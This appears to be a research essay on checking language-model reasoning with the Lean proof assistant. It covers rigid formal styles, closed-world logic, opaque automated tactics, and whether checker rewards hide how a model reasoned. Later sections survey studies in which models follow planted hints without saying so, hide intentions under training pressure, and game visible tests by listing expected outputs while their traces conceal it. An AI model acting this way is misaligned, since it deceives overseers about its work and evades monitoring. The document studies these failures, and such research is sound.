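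Perrier went further with a rigid grammar, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 48.9%. The looser version used hints and lighter masking instead. The drop is the most direct evidence that a formal style of reasoning hurts performance, but it may not mean that the model reasoned worse. Perrier reports that the rigid grammar drastically reduced coverage, and the score counts abstentions as errors. Perrier doesn't report how many questions went unanswered under the rigid grammar, so the 20.9-point drop could come from wrong answers, missing ones or both.

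## What is lost when one formal style is favoured?

A formal language makes some arguments easy to write and others very hard. Checking steps in that language therefore favours the arguments that are easy to write, whether or not they are better reasoning. The checker can reject a sound step that is awkward to encode and accept a proof that does not explain why the claim is true.

### Sound steps that fail in Lean

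Suppose a model writes "a equals b and b is 5, so a is 5", and pairs the sentence with this proof:

```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b) (hb : b = 5) : a = 5 := by
  rw [← h]
  exact hb
```

The command rw rewrites the goal using an equation. With the arrow, it replaces b with a, but the goal, a = 5, contains no b, so Lean reports an error. The original sentence is sound, and deleting the arrow fixes the proof.

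Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who use Lean's verdicts to label the sentences of prose proofs, measured how often this happens. They asked Claude Opus 5 to name the first incorrect step, if any, in each of 100 sampled proofs without seeing the labels, and got 99 usable answers. Claude disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A pass from Lean was therefore much more reliable than a failure.

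In another audit, the same judge looked at 30 failed steps from each of six classes. A model had sorted the failures into these classes, four for problems with the formal code and two for mistakes in the mathematics.

| Class of failure | What went wrong | Share of failed proofs | Judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal: wrong rewrite direction | An invalid or reversed rewrite, as above | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |
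| Formal: theorem misapplied | A lemma whose hypotheses don't hold as stated | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Formal: other | Anything not covered elsewhere | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
| Formal: automation misused | An automatic tactic that can't close the goal | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | A claim without support from earlier steps | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Mathematical: invalid inequality bound | A bound that is wrong or has no justification | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |

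The judge found 77% to 93% of the formal failures sound, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed all proofs in those classes from their data. They kept the mathematical classes, although the judge had found 43% of the steps sound in each of the two it examined. They explain that most of these sound steps had Lean code that failed for formal reasons, and that the sorting model misclassified them. By my arithmetic, the two classes make up about half of the remaining failed proofs. If the audit is representative, at least a fifth of the remaining "first errors" aren't errors.

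These figures are rough. Each class had 30 steps, so a count of 13 sound steps is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths. The judge was a single model related to the Claude models that wrote the proofs, and an overly lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

One proof in their benchmark shows how a formal label can be attached to the wrong step. The theorem is that among any 1,985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. There are nine such primes, and each divides a given number either an odd or an even number of times, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square.

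Step 5 claims that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. While more than 512 numbers remain, two must match, so the proof sets that pair aside and repeats. Lean rejected the code for this step, and the step was labelled "unjustified assumption". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agree that the argument doesn't justify the count, but I think it does. Setting aside one pair leaves n − 2 numbers, and if those contain at least (n − 2 − 512)/2 pairs, adding the first pair back gives at least (n − 512)/2.

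The gap is in step 6, which swaps the pairs for a set of square roots, one per pair. Different pairs can have the same root (1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6²), so there may be fewer roots than pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both objected at step 6, and the benchmark counts their answers as wrong. A small verifier trained on Lean labels flagged step 5 and got full credit. The Lean code for step 5 already seems to count roots instead of pairs, which may be why that step failed.

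### When "not proved" means "false"

Lean's logic also fixes what counts as false. Suppose a timetable lists no train at 3 a.m. Most people conclude that there isn't one because they assume the timetable is complete, which logicians call a closed-world assumption. Classical logic doesn't make this assumption, so Lean can't prove from the listed trains alone that a 3 a.m. train does or doesn't exist.

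Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) encountered this difference in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* with a benchmark of facts, rules and true-or-false questions. The benchmark labels a claim false whenever it doesn't follow from the facts and rules. A program translated 187 of the questions into Lean, which then tried to prove the claims labelled true and refute those labelled false.

| Version of the problem | True claims proved | False claims refuted |
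|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| A redundant rule removed | 42 of 42 | None in the sample |
| An essential rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| A contradictory fact added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

The third row isolates the cause. Suppose the fact is "Anne is kind", the rule is "kind people are friendly", and the claim is that Anne is friendly. Removing the rule changes the benchmark's label from true to false. Lean can no longer prove the claim but cannot disprove it either, because the remaining fact doesn't rule it out.

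Anything can be proved from contradictory facts, so some of the 18 refutations may have nothing to do with the claim. The 60% in the row below therefore may not indicate better agreement.

The closed-world assumption also makes conclusions revisable. Adding a 3 a.m. train to the timetable overturns the earlier conclusion that there isn't one, whereas in classical logic an extra premise never invalidates a proof. Much everyday reasoning relies on defaults and exceptions, so a checker limited to classical logic will leave a lot of it undecided. A model rewarded only on Lean's verdict would have received no reward for 52 of the 82 correct "false" answers in this sample.

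Bao and colleagues propose two repairs. The first adds an axiom that anything the rules can't derive is false, which makes the assumption explicit, so a reader can question it. They chose the second, which uses Lean for "true" verdicts and, for "false" ones, a simple program that applies the rules until nothing new follows.

### Reasoning from pictures

Some arguments depend on looking at a drawing. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (Litterick, Vernitski and Woods, 2026) describes one about mappings of the numbers 0 to 3. The drawing has the numbers clockwise around a circle and again around a larger circle, with a line joining each number on one circle to the number it is mapped to on the other. If the lines can be drawn without crossing, the mapping preserves orientation. Sending 0, 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 3, 0 preserves orientation because it only rotates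 the circle. Sending them to 0, 1, 0, 1 does not, as a few attempts at drawing the lines make clear.

Instead of circles, the Lean version uses the sequence of partners and counts the places where the next number is smaller, treating the first number as following the last. Orientation is preserved if there is at most one such drop, so 0, 1, 0, 1, which has two, does not preserve it. Expressing this took several definitions, including one that copies the last number to the front of the list so that Lean can compare the two ends.

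Those definitions were good for calculating but bad for proving. Even proving that part of an increasing sequence is increasing would have taken dozens of lines, whereas the proof took two with a definition from Lean's library. Litterick and colleagues did not formalise a published theorem about these sequences because it would have taken too much work.

They write that arguments resting on intuition, including many geometric ones, "cannot be encoded". Even if that is true, the theorems those arguments support may still have formal proofs. Jeremy Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, mentions a Lean proof, made with language models in five days, that classifies the convex regular polytopes in all dimensions. These shapes generalise the cube and the other Platonic solids, and the standard book on them often relies on geometric intuition.

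Giving up the picture can also be an improvement. Checking every group of three numbers is not always enough, because any three numbers from 0, 1, 0, 1 pass the test but all four together fail. Two published papers overlooked this exception and later needed corrections.

### Proofs that pass and explain little

The opposite error is easy to produce. The inequality ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2 holds because a square is never negative. Here are two proofs:

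```lean
theorem steps (a b : ℝ) : a * b ≤ (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) / 2 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have h2 : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * (a * b) + b ^ 2 := by ring
  linarith

theorem oneCall (a b : ℝ) : a * b ≤ (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) / 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The proof of `steps` states that (a − b)² is at least 0, expands the square, and rearranges. In `oneCall`, the tactic `nlinarith` takes the same fact as a hint and searches for a combination of products and sums that proves the goal. A mathematician would guess the argument from the hint, but a student would learn only that the inequality is true.

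Lean makes no distinction between them:

```lean
example : steps = oneCall := rfl
```

This line compiles because of proof irrelevance. A reward that depends only on whether a proof passes would be the same for both proofs, and oneCall has fewer lines in which to make a mistake. One would expect such a reward to produce Lean proofs like those that shrank to a single call to simp in Chen and colleagues' training experiment.

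Jeremy Tan's list of Lean tactics gives an informal equivalent for each, which shows where information is lost. The tactic `have` corresponds to a statement that the author first proves an auxiliary lemma, while `simp` corresponds to "Simplifying gives the result (details are left to the reader)". Litterick and colleagues call `simp` a black box because it hides these details, although a variant, `simp?`, lists the rules it used.

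Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, tested provers on 5,560 formal problems and found that they often replace several steps of reasoning with one automatic tactic. A language model classified the mistakes in 100 failed proofs from each of five provers, and experts corrected its classifications. Misuse of automation appeared in between 43% (Kimina) and 78% (Goedel) of each prover's failures. These figures cover only failed proofs by provers from early 2025, so they don't show how many accepted proofs are opaque.

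One failure concerns this inequality for positive a, b and c:

1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc)

To prove that 1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc) for positive a, b and c, the prover called nlinarith almost immediately. Clearing the fractions produces a polynomial of degree nine in three variables, which is far beyond what the tactic can handle. There is a short proof. Since a³ + b³ ≥ ab(a + b), the first fraction is at most c/(abc(a + b + c)), the others have similar bounds, and the three bounds add up to exactly 1/(abc). Yu and colleagues suggest a different short proof that bounds each fraction by 1/(abc), but as printed it doesn't work, because those bounds add up to 3/(abc). Lean would have rejected that proof, so even an awkward formal style is useful for catching errors.

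### Terms, tactics and stated claims

People who write Lean choose among several styles, and each shows the reader something different.

A term proof writes out the proof object directly, such as "h hp" for modus ponens. Wang and colleagues note that this style is common in Lean's library and suits short corollaries of existing theorems, but that long terms are hard to work with. The reader sees which facts the proof uses and in what order, but has to work out what each nested part proves.

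A tactic proof is easier to write one step at a time, and models usually write this way. But the file contains the commands and not the goals between them. Without Lean's display, which shows the goal at each point, a reader has to keep track of the goals in their head.

A declarative proof states the intermediate claims and justifies each one, as in the theorem called steps, where the "have" lines read almost like textbook sentences. It is longer, and a claim stated in the wrong form can block the proof, but readers can follow the argument even if a tactic proves the individual claims. It also suits a checker that has to pair sentences with code, because each claim can be matched to a sentence. Wang and colleagues' system similarly turns a prose proof into a series of intermediate proof states and only then looks for tactics to connect them.

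None of these styles guarantees readability. Jeremy Tan calls a formal proof readable when a person can understand it as easily as the informal version, and much of his paper is about definitions. He argues that language models working without careful human guidance produce proofs with non-standard definitions and disorganised code, which he calls "write-only". He contrasts these proofs with his own library, written without language models, so he isn't a neutral judge. He does allow that a few projects use models well.

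Access to the library seems to make proofs more readable. In *REAL-Prover*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a prover that receives relevant library theorems at each step. They report that it often writes more readable proofs than the version without retrieval, but they give only two examples.

### Does a training style change the arguments a model tries?

A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same theorems, with the proofs in a different style for each copy, and compare the arguments the copies attempt. None of these studies included such a test, though some results come close.

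Wang and colleagues used prompting to change the argument. One competition problem asks for a proof that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112 when a, m and c are whole numbers that add up to 12. The usual proof rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13. The product is largest when the factors are equal, which gives 5³ − 13 = 112. The Lean proof instead checks every value of a, m and c from 0 to 12, up to 2,197 combinations.

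The human proof and the enumeration are both valid, but the human proof adapts to any total, while the enumeration has to start again if 12 becomes 15. The model is prompted to ignore the human proof in problems like this and enumerate the cases. Wang and colleagues also say that "without loss of generality", where a proof treats one of several symmetric cases, is hard to formalise. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since Lean's library has a tactic for it, but the author still has to prove the symmetry that a textbook proof would assume.

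Shen and colleagues trained two versions of a prover on the same proofs, one with retrieved theorems in its input and one without. The version with retrieval solved 56.7% of a set of university algebra problems, compared with 44.7% for the version without, and in their examples it relied on library results. The comparison varies the available facts but not the proof style.

Yu and colleagues found that provers did slightly worse when the prompt included a human solution than when they wrote their own plan. With 3,200 attempts per problem, one prover solved 49.2% of 425 problems with the human solution and 50.6% with its own plan. For a second prover, the gap was half a percentage point, or about two problems. This could mean that training had made human arguments unfamiliar to the models, and Yu and colleagues suggest a mismatch between informal reasoning and Lean's tactics.

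Yu and colleagues' main example doesn't support that reading. The task was to prove that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no solution in whole numbers. In the human-style outline, the contradiction was supposed to come from comparing remainders after division by 7. The model's own plan used remainders after division by 13, and its proof passed. Yu and colleagues call the outline correct at a high level and attribute the failure to missing details. But if x and y are both multiples of 7, both sides of the equation leave remainder 0, so there is no contradiction and adding detail could not have made the proof pass.

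### Can readability come later?

Many people who use proof assistants would reply that correctness is what matters, since a valid proof settles the question and someone can tidy it up afterwards. This is a good reply for the steps in a chain of thought. Anyone who dislikes the call to nlinarith above can expand it into the three-line version and compile it again. Lean rechecks the result, so rewriting a proof for clarity can't damage the theorem as long as its statement and definitions stay the same.

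However, tidying up can lose some of the benefits of formalising, because they come from understanding the proof while writing it. When Jeremy Tan formalised a published result on sums of integers, he found an error in it. The error was the claim that a certain number could share no factor with the prime 101 because it is larger than 101. One of the permitted choices makes the number a multiple of 101. A model that proved the theorem by another route might never have come across this mistake. In the Carleson project, a large collaborative formalisation in analysis, contributors cut the exponent in the main bound to about a tenth of its original size soon after they completed the proof.

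It is doubtful that anyone could restore readability at a very large scale. The Lean library that Alpöge published as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has about 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person working full time would need about 24 years to read it. A summary with one 20-word sentence for each of its 175,187 modules would run to 3.5 million words, or about 35 long books.

A model could write a shorter account in prose, but the kernel can't check prose, so readers would have to trust that it describes the proof that passed. Reorganising the Lean code into well-chosen lemmas would be safer, since the kernel can check every version. Some groups are trying to do this with teams of models. The developers of a Lean proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a landmark result in algebra, designed their system to extract shared definitions and lemmas that others could build on. Jeremy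 Tan argues that such systems can't produce a library of that quality. If he is right, people would have to do much of the reorganising themselves, which isn't realistic for 17 million lines.

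## Does feedback from a checker hide how the model reasoned?

A short, well-organised proof shows why a theorem is true, but not necessarily how the model that wrote it reached its answer. The argument that a passed check doesn't show this either has two premises:

1. A checker's verdict depends only on the text that the model submits.
2. A model can write the same text whether or not those steps produced its answer.

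If a checker's verdict depends only on a trace's text, a faithful trace and an unfaithful one with the same text get the same verdict, so a pass can't show that a trace is faithful.

The premise about verdicts holds by design. Suppose one model counts 4, 8, 12 to find out whether 4 children can share 12 biscuits equally, while another simply recalls that they can. Both might submit the same proof:

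```lean
example : 4 ∣ 12 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

Lean accepts it both times, because the file contains no trace of the counting or the recall.

The premise about models is less certain. A model can compute only so much before its first token, so it may have to write out some steps, and use them, to solve a hard problem. The premise is most likely to hold for easy questions and for proofs that follow long reasoning, because the model may already have the answer when it starts the proof.

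Experiments with hints show how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of planted hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

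A formal check would catch some of these omissions, mainly those where the hint is wrong. No valid derivation from true premises can reach a wrong answer, so a model that follows a wrong hint has to include an invalid step or a false premise. When the hint is right, a valid derivation exists, and the model can print it without mentioning the hint.

Reading the text with a model instead of a program doesn't help much. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect unfaithful traces on five datasets, using balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing. A language model that read only the text of Qwen3's traces averaged about 0.58. Even a classifier that used Qwen3's internal states averaged only 0.75.

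A pass could still be evidence of faithfulness, even though the argument shows that it isn't proof. Suppose half of all traces are faithful, and the checker passes 60% of the faithful traces and 40% of the others. A trace that passes then has a 60% chance of being faithful. But the rates could be reversed, because a model that already knows the answer can write a tidy derivation, while a faithful trace includes any mistakes the model made along the way. In that case, a pass would lower the chance of faithfulness from 50% to 40%. Using a pass as evidence therefore requires measuring both rates.

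### What Perrier's certificate shows

Perrier makes the opposite claim, that converting a trace into a well-typed proof provides a "certificate of its computational faithfulness". To support it, Perrier compared the typed programs that GPT-5 wrote with its reasoning in prose:

| Alignment | Operations that match the prose | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 43% |
| Partial | 50–99% | 38% |
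| Low | Under 50% | 19% |

Perrier takes the high alignment as evidence that the programs capture computational structure and aren't rationalisations after the fact. But GPT-5 wrote both the program and the explanation. If it had recalled that there are 187 raspberries, it could have written the two to match without using either to reach the answer. The comparison tests whether two accounts by the same model agree, and in more than half of the runs they agree only partly.

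It is also unclear which runs the table covers. Perrier writes that certification filters out weakly aligned traces, but the table's caption describes the 81% with full or partial alignment as a share of certified runs. If the caption is right, the other 19% also passed certification. None of the five measures behind the certificate compares the program with the prose, so it is not obvious how certification could filter out mismatches between them.

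In the conclusion, Perrier also cites the accuracy of certified runs, above 90% with the strict gate, as validation that type-checking reliably signals faithfulness. Accuracy can't validate that, because a recalled answer can be as accurate as a derived one. Perrier concedes that the traces in the experiments don't necessarily drive the model, and suggests applying the method to a model's internal activations.

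It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the text describes a computation that gives the answer. The certificate comes close to showing this, since the raspberry program returns 187 when run. The system could go further by ignoring the answer that GPT-5 writes and using the program's output, so that the answer would depend on the program by construction. Young describes an existing method like this, in which a model translates the question into Python or another symbolic language before it is solved. Even so, the program wouldn't show why the model chose those operations. If the model had written 6 + 20 + 67, the program would return 93 without explaining why the model chose the first plus sign.

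### Wrong turns that disappear

Feedback from a checker can also remove evidence about the reasoning. In a repair loop, a model submits a proof, reads the error message, changes the proof and submits it again until it passes. A model that believes the biscuit fallacy might start with this:

```lean
example (rule : 4 ∣ 12 → 2 ∣ 12) (even : 2 ∣ 12) : 4 ∣ 12 := rule even
```

Lean reports a type mismatch, and the model replaces the last two words:

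```lean
example (rule : 4 ∣ 12 → 2 ∣ 12) (even : 2 ∣ 12) : 4 ∣ 12 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The final file passes the checker, and someone who sees only that file will conclude that the model used 4 × 3 = 12. They won't learn that it first tried to infer divisibility by 4 from evenness, or that it may make the same inference about 14 biscuits when no checker is available.

Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence of skill. If a model has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will pass at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. A reader who sees only successful proofs can't distinguish this model from one that usually passes on its first attempt.

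When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built their training data for proof verifiers, they never showed Lean's output to the model that wrote the proofs. With that feedback, the model "would repair its mistakes or give up", and they would lose the genuine errors they wanted to label. They also never told the model to make mistakes. They were collecting realistic errors, not studying faithfulness, but an auditor who wants to know how a model reasons needs the same errors.

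Repairs to ordinary reasoning can also remove information. The model deleted its caveat about jurisdiction to satisfy VeriCoT, so readers of the revised trace can't tell that it had a doubt.

The simplest remedy is to keep every submission with its error message. HERMES is designed to do part of this. The model calls the checker in the middle of its reasoning, so a rejected step stays in the text above the verdict. A complete log still contains only what the model submitted, but it would have revealed the biscuit fallacy.

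### Do answers depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether training with automatically checked answers makes a model rely on its trace. Their main measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), works by cutting the trace short. They keep the first k tokens of a trace, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives the answer it gave originally. With all T tokens, the probability is p_T. Then:

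CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. Suppose p_T is 0.9. If p_k is also 0.9 for every k, the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything, and CIR is 0. If p_k is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 after that, CIR is about 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms).

If the decisive step comes a tenth of the way through the trace and the rest is padding, CIR is only about 0.05, even though the answer depended on the trace. A low score can therefore mean either that the answer didn't depend on the trace or that the decisive step came early.

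They also measured sufficiency, which is whether someone could recover the answer from the trace alone. They deleted the answer from the trace and asked GPT-4o mini to solve the problem twice, once with the question and once without. The trace counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. A trace can pass this test even if it is missing steps.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

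Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the models to answer directly, to rule out that the models had used their reasoning early and then padded it. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the copies that answered directly did about as well as those that reasoned, and slightly better on average. On the remaining tasks, the copies that reasoned scored about 18 points higher. This is good evidence that reasoning contributed little to the answers on the tasks where both measures were low. But these are short puzzles and a small model, and models may be less able to solve harder problems without reasoning first.

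Two changes helped. The first was to train the model on worked solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before the reward training. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 solutions per task raised CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and also raised accuracy. The second was to reward CIR or sufficiency as well as the final answer. Training on either measure generally raised the other without lowering accuracy.

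One of the paper's examples shows that a trace can score well on measures of dependence and sufficiency and still contain an invalid step. The task is to transform a small grid of numbers, and the trace comes from a model that had learned from worked solutions. As printed, the trace correctly crops the row 5, 5, 8 to 5, 8 but then gives it as 5, 5 in the final grid. Comparing the two rows would catch the mistake, but the measures don't test for it.

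### Prose that agrees with a verdict

Another approach is to train the model's internal states to agree with a checker. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) gave small models prose explanations, each followed by a claim about something a program can check, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. They trained the models until a simple classifier could predict the program's verdict from the hidden states (the numbers a model computes internally) produced while processing the explanation.

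Training on 1,000 examples labelled by Lean raised the classifier's accuracy from about 50% to 100%. But when a correct proof came with an explanation of why it supposedly failed, the classifier predicted failure every time, so it was following the words of the explanation rather than the proof. This isn't surprising, because the explanations came from separate sets of stock sentences for accepted and rejected proofs.

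The clearest failure came from explanations of computer programs. The model had to describe a program and state facts about it, such as how its running time grows with the input length n. The classifier recovered these facts from the hidden states 98.6% of the time on average. For a program that sorts a list, the model's formal labels correctly gave a running time proportional to n², but its prose described a program that adds up a list in time proportional to n. In a controlled rerun, the prose gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, below the one third expected from random guessing among three options.

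The experiment's design partly caused this result, because Ananthula and Kumarappan trained the models on explanations that didn't match the programs. The more informative finding is that increasing the weight on the classifier's predictions by a factor of up to 10,000 didn't improve the prose. The classifier already predicted perfectly after one pass through the data, so there was no error left to correct. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 124 million parameters in these tests. "Unfaithful" here means only that the prose and the labels describe different programs, which Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge is weaker than showing what caused the answer.

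One proposal is to reward the model for the text it writes instead. That would let training directly influence the prose, but it creates a different problem.

### Writing for the checker

Rewarding text makes it more likely, whatever computation produced it. The table shows the rewards three responses would get on a question that includes a professor's correct guess. One scheme rewards right answers, and the other, from Chen and colleagues, gives a right answer full reward only if every step passes.

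| Written reasoning | What the model relied on | Reward for the answer | Reward for checked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The professor says yes, so yes" | The professor's guess | 1 | 0.3 |
| A valid derivation | The derivation | 1 | 1.0 |
| A valid derivation | The professor's guess | 1 | 1.0 |

The reward for the answer is the same in all three cases. The reward for checked steps is higher for either derivation than for admitting the shortcut, and it can't distinguish the derivation the model used from the one it didn't. It therefore discourages the admission, whether or not the model stops taking the shortcut.

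Research on obfuscation has found that a model trained against suspicious-looking reasoning can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. A trace that training doesn't reward directly is therefore useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that such a trace may contain information that the model is rewarded for leaving out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave.

A formal process reward differs somewhat from a penalty for suspicious reasoning. It penalises steps that don't follow from their premises, and most of these are ordinary mistakes rather than admissions of wrongdoing. To earn the reward on a new problem with no hint, the model has to produce a derivation that works, which may teach it to derive answers. Yu and colleagues found that answers tended to depend on traces with concrete steps and visible calculations, which a formal reward favours. But this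 is a correlation, and their study didn't use formal step checks. Chen and colleagues' judge graded whether the reasoning was valid, so their results don't establish whether the model used that reasoning.

The pressure to write for the checker is probably strongest when a problem is easy enough for the model to answer without writing out the steps. The model can then earn the full reward with a derivation it didn't use to find the answer. On hard problems, the model is more likely to have found the answer through the derivation.

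### When validity is enough

How a model found a proof doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. People accept human proofs on the same terms, and a mathematician who guessed the key lemma doesn't have to explain how. Lean has a similar rule, called proof irrelevance, which treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

This reply is right about the theorem, but it fails when people use the proof to predict what the model will do elsewhere. A verified answer about 12 biscuits is safe to rely on, but it doesn't show that the model will answer correctly about 14, or about a legal question that no program can check. It also doesn't explain why the model chose to prove that theorem, or which premises it considered and left out. VeriCoT's passes depend on premises that a model selected, so why it selected them matters even to a reader who cares only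 about the conclusion.

### Keeping private reasoning out of the reward

A developer can let the model reason privately and check only a separate proof that it submits. The checker then puts no direct pressure on the private text, so a person or another model can still read it for signs of a shortcut. Young's results suggest that this text is worth keeping. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of private reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to users did. Young thinks models suppress the acknowledgment, though an answer may also omit it because it only summarizes the reasoning.

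The checker's feedback still puts some pressure on the model's private reasoning, because GRPO gives credit to every token in a response. Reasoning that tends to come before accepted proofs becomes more likely, whether or not it is honest.

Developers can also let graders score the chain of thought by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, covers a case at OpenAI where automated graders did this during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI argued that this hadn't damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

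OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning, at the scale used for the company's leading models at the time, did not appear to make them meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. This is compatible with the falls in CIR that Yu and colleagues found, because OpenAI measured how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour. A trace can reveal an intention to cheat even if the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

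### Training the answer to depend on the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to make the model use its reasoning. They describe three properties of a faithful trace. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

- Sufficiency means that the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, or H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness means that, once someone has read the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
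- Necessity means that changing the trace changes the answer.

The case of a professor's guess that changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning violates completeness.

Normally, the answer's tokens can draw on both the prompt and the trace. Jia and colleagues leave the rewards alone and change how training updates the model. The update mask stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update calculation. The gradient mask leaves that calculation unchanged but blocks the part of the update that would strengthen the direct route from prompt to answer. CoT Gradient lets only the trace's tokens change the model's parameters directly. FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt so that relying on it works less well. When the trained model answers a user, it can still draw on the prompt.

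The tests used arithmetic problems that came with a guess by a "Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a model with one billion parameters increasingly followed wrong guesses, while its traces seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods substantially raised the share of traces that contained it. This share is a loose measure, because when the guess is right, a model that solves the problem without using the guess also writes that number. A better test changed the number in either the prompt or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, changes to the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, changes to the trace continued to affect the answer at least roughly as much as changes to the prompt.

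In another experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests that they could see. They soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because many solutions listed the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed this trick. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the traces revealed it much more often, though the models kept using it.

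The improvement carried over to hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then added wrong ones at test time. The model trained with CoT Gradient matched the ordinarily trained model on accuracy and followed the wrong hints about as often, but its traces kept showing the influence of the hints, while the other model's traces showed it less and less.

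These models are small, and measuring dependence is still difficult. One of the paper's measures of necessity gave a higher score to the less faithful of two models, so Jia and colleagues rely mainly on a gradient-based measure, which ranked the two correctly.

Their methods don't alter the reward, so a developer could combine them with formal checks on each step. But the two might conflict. A trace containing "I'll list the expected outputs" is faithful, but listing outputs doesn't repair the program, so a reward for valid steps would penalise a sentence that the other method encourages.
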